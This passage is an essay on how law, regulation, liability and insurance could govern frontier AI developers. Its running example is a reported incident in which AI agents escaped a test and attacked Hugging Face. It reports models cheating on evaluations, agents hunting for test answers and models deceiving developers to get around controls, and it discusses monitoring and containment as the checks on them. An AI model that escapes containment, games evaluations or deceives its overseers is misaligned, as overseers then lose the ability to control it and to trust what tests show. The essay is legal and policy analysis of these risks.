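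If so, it is a licence without published conditions. A manufacturer can read what the FAA requires before designing an aircraft. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the procedures and court review that apply to other agencies. Officials can therefore act quickly, but a developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are preventing a disaster or punishing a company they dislike.

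| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Main sanctions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
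| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
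| US pre-release access | Developers of the most advanced models | Access for the government up to 30 days before release | None in the order itself | In use, with terms largely unpublished |
| US export controls | Anyone holding technology that the Commerce Department controls | Permission before giving it to certain foreigners | Suspension of a model, fines, prosecution | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |

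Three proposals in Congress would give federal powers over AI a firmer legal basis. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else the government could stop.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block a model it found dangerous but could not penalise a developer for falling short of one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require government approval before anyone could release an advanced model, as with aircraft certification.

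Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in development. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could slow the development of even those models that customers would never use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and none of the three proposals is law.

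All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 already gives federal rules a more limited role, letting a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following designated federal rules that are at least as strict, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

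### What a rule can prescribe so far

Most technical standards for AI describe how a company should manage its risks but do not set a level of safety that a model must meet. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews that an organisation should have. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and similarly general. Kierans and colleagues want the framework's next version to make developers record which trade-offs they accept and why.

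Article 55 provides for a European standard for frontier models, and developers who follow it would be presumed to comply. Until that standard exists, the Code of Practice serves in its place. Standards for high-risk uses of AI have also been delayed, which is largely why the EU decided to postpone the rules for those uses.

A legislature could still require developers today to run monitoring software on every evaluation of a dangerous ability, keep such evaluations off the internet, and name someone who can halt them. It could also limit which employees can copy a model's weights and set a deadline for reporting an escape. An inspector can check compliance with each of these rules from logs and access records. The monitoring rule alone would have covered OpenAI's July evaluations.

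Nobody can yet write a rule for AI equivalent to a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Such a rule would require a reliable estimate of how often a model will deceive its developer or escape from a test under conditions nobody has tried. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the model performs poorly, the testers may only have failed to find the right way to bring the ability out.

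Models also interfere with the measurement by cheating. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, so if a regulator had set a threshold on that test, the score would have been worthless. Engineers who bend a wing until it snaps do not have this problem.

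Aviation dealt with a milder version of this problem by regulating how engineers produce software. The approach should transfer fairly well to security, monitoring and record-keeping. It is less convincing for the model itself, because developers cannot trace the billions of numbers inside a language model to specific requirements, as engineers can with lines of flight software. A developer could therefore meet 71 objectives for careful training and still not understand the resulting model.

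### The incident that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of these laws. In California, OpenAI apparently did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

The explanation is the definition of a reportable incident, which California shares with New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena count four types of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents clearly escaped, but it is debatable whether they "deceived" anyone, and even more debatable whether an attack with limited damage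 made a catastrophe more likely. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would often need the report to determine whether the developer had to file one.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts that did not trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even a mandatory report might have contained little more than a date and a short summary. The quarterly assessments of internal models might have been more useful, but the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack exempts them from the state's public records law. The public therefore cannot check whether OpenAI warned the state of this danger.

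Wiener thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Newsom moved some way towards this view in September. He ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

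The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On 11 September a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes as a new step in connection with specific incidents.

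OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

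It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Some lawyers think the exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that led the attack.

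The Commission has a reasonable answer, since Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. It could also argue that an agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, may be easier to bring under the rules if it was already on the European market. But if the exemption applies, Europe's strictest duties would not cover some of the most capable models at the stage when developers understand them least.

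American authorities have mostly relied on laws written for other purposes. California's attorney general sued OpenAI for nuisance and deception. Alabama's attorney general joined other states in a letter demanding transparency, then opened an investigation into the company under consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

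The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

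The FTC can compare a company's conduct with its advertising, which may be enough if a developer exaggerated its safeguards. But it has no technical standard for containing a model by which to judge that conduct. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. By early December none of these inquiries, in Europe or the US, was known to have led to a penalty.

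### Too few experts, too slow

Critics of binding rules doubt that regulators understand AI well enough to enforce them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office, but regulators cannot easily match frontier developers' pay.

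A regulator can be useful without being as skilled as the developer. Checking whether monitoring software was running takes much less expertise than building the model it monitors. Full access to a model also helps, because outside specialists can then do the difficult work for the regulator.

But such specialists are scarce, and developers employ or pay many of them. The European Commission also requires at least four-fifths of the AI Act's scientific panel to come from the EU or a few neighbouring countries, while most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Still, giving up on expertise altogether would leave regulators dependent on the companies they oversee. In aviation, when 45 officials oversee 1,500 of a company's employees, the company largely decides what the officials see.

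Delay is a serious objection too. The FAA estimates that approving a completely new aircraft takes five to nine years, and frontier models are out of date long before that. If the medication model prevents more errors than it causes, patients are also worse off for every month that approval takes.

This is a reason to require prior approval only for the most dangerous abilities, and to let regulators revise technical rules without waiting for a new statute. Arnold and Llerena recommend such rulemaking powers, as well as periodic reports that are not tied to a launch date. These reports would also cover internal models, and nobody would have to rush a safety assessment the week before a release. Regulators can act quickly if they already have the authority, as the FAA did with Boeing's production. The Commission, by contrast, has spent more than four months since the July attack on talks and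 information requests, partly because it prefers dialogue to formal measures.

### Captured or outwitted

A regulator that works closely with an industry may come to share its interests, which economists call capture. The FAA's trust in Boeing is a well-known example. AI developers are already helping to write their own industry's rules. OpenAI fought California's earlier attempts at regulation, but after the July attack it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It may well have changed its mind after losing control of its own agents, but a large company can also afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. Anthropic circulated a federal bill under which the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

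Having no regulator is a poor remedy, because the company can then set its own rules without needing to lobby. Overlapping authorities give more protection. When the FAA hesitated after the second 737 MAX crash, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed within days. California's attorney general and the European Commission could likewise act on AI when the US federal government hesitates, provided Congress does not override state law and Europe does not yield to American pressure.

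Developers may also obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as Boeing did when it classified a faulty MCAS as less than catastrophic. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's existing framework. The older framework provides for outside testing and applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one only allows for outside advice and mostly concerns models released to others. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework.

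The law allowed OpenAI to do this because it let the company choose what to promise. Legislators could make this harder by setting a minimum list of tests and extending it to internal models. They would still need to set a minimum standard for each test because, as Arnold and Llerena warn, a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. An open-ended duty to reduce serious risks, like the one in Article 55, can cover some of what a list leaves out, but the regulator must be the one to decide whether the developer has done enough.

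## Liability to people who are harmed

If no regulator stops the medication model, the injured patients can still sue its developer. Unlike Boeing's shareholders, they don't have to show that most of a board acted in bad faith, and any damages go to them. How much the threat of damages makes the developer more careful depends on what the patients have to prove and whether the developer can pay them.

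### The patients' negligence claim

A negligence claim requires that the developer owed the patients a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

Duty would be the easiest element to establish against a company that sells a model to schedule medication, because the company can foresee that a bad schedule will hurt someone. Duty is harder to establish when a stranger does the damage, for example by using a model to break into a hospital's computers, because people generally have no duty to control strangers. The victims would have to argue that the developer itself created the danger by releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

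To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. Judge Learned Hand, who had excused the inexperienced director, put this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

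B < P × L

Suppose a two-month test of a model would cost its developer $20 million, mostly in lost sales. If the developer releases the model without the test, there is a 5% chance that a fault will do $600 million of harm to patients, so the expected harm is $30 million. If the test is sure to catch the fault, skipping it is negligent, because the expected harm it would prevent is greater than its cost. If the test would catch only half of such faults, it would prevent $15 million of expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

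In the formula, L includes everyone's losses, even those of injured people who own no shares, whereas the hospital board could satisfy its duty to shareholders by considering only what an accident would cost the company. B should also include the good the model would have done in those two months, which could be considerable if it prevents other medication errors.

Judges rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic. In AI cases, the two sides would argue mainly about P. An expert who put the chance of a fault at 2% would get an expected harm of $12 million and conclude that the developer had been careful enough. For an accident that has never happened, such as a model disabling a power grid, experts' estimates of P could differ by a factor of a thousand.

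The developer might reply that its rivals don't run the test either. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two coal barges had sunk in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed a forecast that would have warned them to take shelter. Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a cheap and available device, and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

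OpenAI told California's attorney general that every major laboratory has the same problem. In a negligence case, that would be some evidence of what is reasonable but not a defence. If it were a defence, the handful of leading AI companies could set their own legal standard by all doing too little.

Proving causation may be the patients' biggest problem. They have to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. The developer will argue that the hospital's nurses should have checked the schedule and that the hospital's own software may have garbled the records. A jury can divide responsibility among several defendants, but the patients still need evidence of what the model did and why, and the developer holds most of it.

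Physical injury counts as damage, but lost income by itself often does not. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when customers left. The Supreme Court of California ruled against them in 2019 because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. If an AI agent shut down a city's payment systems for a week, most shops that lost trade would probably face the same obstacle.

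### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. For example, a demolition company that uses explosives is generally liable when the blast damages a neighbour's house, because blasting remains very dangerous however careful the company is.

A careful developer is not liable in negligence for accidents that its precautions fail to prevent, so it can ignore them when deciding whether to release a model at all. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, and courts no longer have to judge whether its tests were good enough, which they may do badly. But because the developer then pays for all the harm its model does and captures only part of the benefit, it may hold back a medical model that would have saved more patients than it injured.

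American courts usually also require that a dangerous activity be uncommon. More than a billion people use AI, but very few companies train frontier models, so a court would have to decide whether the relevant activity is using a chatbot or building one.

Manufacturers are also liable for defective products, and lawyers often call this strict liability as well. The label is accurate for a manufacturing fault, such as a flaw in the glass that makes a bottle explode. For a faulty design, most American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to the test for negligence. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service.

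The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 settles that last point by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. A European patient will have to show that the medication model was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless.

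Under the directive, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court must then presume whichever the patient has shown to be likely, and the developer has to disprove it. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, but only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked cannot.

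A developer can escape liability under the directive if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may limit this defence. The defence should fail in the hospital example because the staff had described the missing test. A developer whose model passed every known test through deception would have a stronger case.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have required developers to disclose evidence and allowed courts to presume, in some cases, that a proven breach of a duty of care had caused the harm. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. A European business that loses money because of an AI system and cannot use the product rules must therefore rely on ordinary national fault law.

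| Type of claim | What the patients must prove | The developer's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care, and this injured them | It was as careful as a reasonable developer would have been |
| Abnormally dangerous activity (US) | The activity is very dangerous even when done carefully, and that danger injured them | The activity is common, or safe if done with care |
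| Defective design (US, most states) | The model is a product, and a feasible safer design would have prevented the injury | The model is a service, or no safer design was practical |
| Revised EU directive | The model was less safe than people may expect, and the defect injured them | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

### Attempts to write the duty down

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have written a negligence-style duty for frontier developers into statute. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

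In August 2024, legislators softened the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how its precautions compared with those of similar companies. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations, but only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

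Supporters said that developers already owed this duty under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly clarified it. Even if that is true, companies had reasons to fight the bill hard. It would have let the attorney general act on an imminent threat, before anyone had a claim for damages. It also named "materially enabling" harm, which would have weakened the argument that only the criminal who misused a model was to blame. SB 53, which replaced the bill, contains no general duty of care.

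Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a developer or user of AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability.

Two bills in Congress take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers for unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developer has published how the model works and what its limits are. Under her bill, injured patients would probably have to sue the hospital instead. That makes sense if the hospital can check the model's work, but the hospital could not have known about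 a fault that the developer never tested for.

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face much more clearly than product liability does. None of these proposals has become law.

### Injury claims in court

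Most injury claims against chatbot makers so far concern users who harmed themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

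In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. The families presumably received money, whereas Boeing's settlement with its shareholders gave none to the families of crash victims. But the companies did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the app was defective, so other developers learned little about what the law requires of them.

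OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia that same May. The radio host Mark Walters had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The judge ruled against Walters for several reasons, including that he had no evidence of carelessness. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. She reasoned that holding the company liable just for releasing a model that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability.

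Walters needed to identify a specific precaution that OpenAI should have taken and did not. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, have tried to do so. They allege that OpenAI cut the planned safety testing of GPT-4o from months to a week to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that their son misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. If the parents can prove the allegation about testing, their case resembles the hospital example, except that they would also have to show that more testing would have changed how the model responded to their son.

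In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a narrower kind of AI. The driver had been reaching for his phone, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame and Tesla one-third. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Tesla contested the verdict. The case shows that the developer of a system that people predictably trust too much can be held liable even when the user makes an obvious mistake.

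State governments have also brought lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states did so in October, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their allegations include that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida has asked for a ban on new models without outside oversight, and its motion is still pending.

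The lawsuits over self-harm have an advantage over many other potential AI claims because the victim used one identifiable product and the conversation survives in a log. Someone injured by a cyberattack that an AI agent carried out might not know which company's model was used.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court in San Francisco to act before a catastrophe. The order they want would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems of that date, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

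The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices they call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

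Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack. It then alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders at length. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2025 put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

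Claims Journal reported that Meta declined to comment and that the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response filed in court.

The groups first have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this California law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups argue they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. A 2023 decision supports this argument. The Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law because the association had spent staff time countering a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count toward this requirement.

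The groups also have to identify what makes the conduct unlawful or unfair. Breaking into a computer system is illegal, but no statute prohibits developing a more capable model. Because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, the groups don't have to wait for a catastrophe, but they must show that the threat is real enough to justify the order. The executives' warnings help them show this, because a company would struggle to dismiss a danger as fanciful after its chief executive has estimated how likely it is. But Amodei's estimate concerns AI's future as a whole and doesn't establish that Anthropic's next model will cause a disaster.

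Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. He objects that the complaint treats developers' incomplete understanding of their models as an inability to control them. He notes that people also use medicines and aircraft whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. However, regulators approve medicines and aircraft before people use them.

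A judge would then have to supervise the order and decide whether a model that is better at biology and worse at hacking is "more capable", and whether an update that makes a model safer and cleverer breaks the freeze. In *Juliana*, judges gave similar reasons for refusing to manage a national climate plan. The freeze would also bind five developers but not their competitors elsewhere. Even before the suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

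California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI four days later, does not have to show that he lost money. He also asked for changes to one company's practices, which a judge can order and check more easily than a freeze on a whole industry. The nonprofits' suit may matter more for the warnings it puts on record. If one of these companies later causes a serious accident, injured people can cite those warnings as evidence that it foresaw the danger.

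### When the damage exceeds the company

Damages beyond what a company can pay give it no further reason to take care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than enough to compensate the patients in the hospital example, and probably the victims of any accident that courts have dealt with so far.

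Liability alone gives a developer too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with $131 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so under Hand's formula the developer must take a $1 billion precaution if it would remove the risk. But the developer can lose at most its $131 billion in damages, so its expected payment is only $131 million. It would be spending $1 billion to save itself $131 million.

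The real gap could be wider, because injured people would have to compete with other creditors, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It could also be narrower, because a company that fails loses its future profits too, and its leaders have reputations and lives to protect. But none of these losses grows much when the disaster gets ten times worse, and after the most extreme disaster there might be no functioning courts in which to sue.

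Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, so law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in his 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that they make developers pay earlier, in cases where a model does limited harm but could easily have done far more. The injured person would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the developer had run.

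Suppose a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, nearly all of it beyond what the developer could pay. If the smaller accident happens, the court charges the developer $1 billion on top of the $100 million, which is the $10 million divided by the one-in-a-hundred chance of that accident. The developer therefore faces an expected bill before release that covers both risks.

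Weil thinks these damages fit best when the same precaution would have prevented the small accident and made the large one less likely. The Hugging Face attack is a good candidate, since better containment and monitoring protect against both kinds of accident. He also argues that courts should treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

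American law makes the proposal difficult. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, but Weil wants them even when the developer meant no harm and was not reckless. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is the ratio in this example. Tesla's were a little under five times its share of the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. A catastrophe that did not happen harmed nobody, so a court might decide that this ruling does not apply, or might find the proposal even more objectionable.

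Juries would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred. If their estimate were a tenth of the true figure, the damages would be a tenth of what they should be. A developer that expects a billion-dollar bill for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. Pilots can report many of their own mistakes to a confidential federal programme that largely protects them from penalties, because aviation authorities value the information more than punishing the pilots. Weil's proposal therefore needs strong rules on disclosure.

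These objections are serious, but they don't refute the basic argument. If courts wait for a catastrophe before imposing damages for catastrophic risk, those damages will make no meaningful difference.

### Making someone else pay

A legislature could instead require every frontier developer to carry insurance, as most places require of drivers. Victims would have someone to collect from. The insurer would also have money at stake before any accident, and might refuse to cover the medication model until somebody had run the missing test. Insurance can make a developer less careful, since the insurer pays for the harm, unless the insurer checks the developer's conduct and charges more for bad behaviour.

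Insurers are not currently offering enough cover. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so this is not a forecast, but after giving such a warning Anthropic cannot easily tell a legislature that the market is already dealing with the problem.

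Ordinary lawsuits are already straining AI companies' insurance. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors and publishers over pirated books. The filing also disclosed uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses. According to EconoFact, OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much insurance as its litigation might require, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That money can pay victims, but setting it aside does not bring in an outsider to inspect the company.

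Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because they have little data. They also fear that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and start-ups are trying to provide the missing cover, according to Trout, who works for one of these start-ups.

More data would help insurers set prices but might not improve safety. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and that insurers never learned to check customers' security well enough to discipline them. The paper recommends that the US government build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential reporting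 system for pilots. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government also ask insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

Nuclear power offers a fuller model. In the 1950s, private insurers refused to cover the worst accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as is available, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide whether to compensate anyone further. For the most serious accidents, operators give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

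Because every nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others behave. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute whose experts inspect and grade plants, and poor performance can raise a plant's insurance costs. Kierans and colleagues cite research involving judges, lawyers and insurers that found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability and help it get insurance and finance. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers in a similar way, with a cap on liability as the reward for good safety practices.

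The cap on liability is the most questionable part of the nuclear system to copy for AI. It makes the judgment-proof problem permanent, because an operator has no financial reason to limit damage beyond $16 billion. The Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over ten times that. In nuclear power, a federal regulator partly makes up for the weakened incentive because it licenses each reactor and can shut it down, but an AI developer could receive a cap without being subject to a similar regulator.

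AI also has too few companies for a large pool. If the five developers in the nonprofits' suit each promised $20 billion, the pool would hold $100 billion, which would cover a severe cyberattack but only 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developers are fierce rivals, and might not want each other's inspectors looking at their models. Bot Mutiny notes that another lawsuit already accuses several of them of an illegal agreement to slow AI development, so inspectors would have to avoid even the appearance of a cartel.

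## How binding rules give duties their content

If a statute had required the missing test on the medication model, the regulator could enforce the statute, a shareholder could cite it against the directors, and an injured patient could cite it in a claim for damages. A new safety rule can therefore strengthen lawsuits that its drafters never had in mind.

### Lawbreaking for profit

Delaware does not let directors break the law on purpose, even when the fine is smaller than the profit. In an October 2026 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee treats a knowing violation of law as a form of bad faith separate from neglect of oversight.

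His example is Massey Energy. In April 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and shareholders accused its leaders of deliberately disregarding safety rules. The following year the Delaware judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and thought the claim strong enough to get past a first hearing. But he refused to block the sale of Massey to a competitor. After the sale, the shareholders no longer owned Massey shares and so could not sue on its behalf. The court dismissed their case in 2017 without deciding whether the directors had breached their duty. (A criminal court had by then sentenced the chief executive, Don Blankenship, to a year in prison for conspiring to violate mine safety standards.)

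Suppose launching a model two months early is worth $50 million to a developer, and the state can fine it at most $1 million. If the early launch only breached a contract, the directors could have the company pay damages and keep the rest of the money. If it broke a statute, treating the fine as a business expense would be disloyal, and the company's charter could not excuse it. A modest fine can therefore matter more to a director than its size suggests. However, a shareholder sues to recover the company's losses, and a company that ended up $49 million richer may not have any. Directors face a much greater risk of liability when the lawbreaking ends in disaster.

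### A cancer drug and a hacked update

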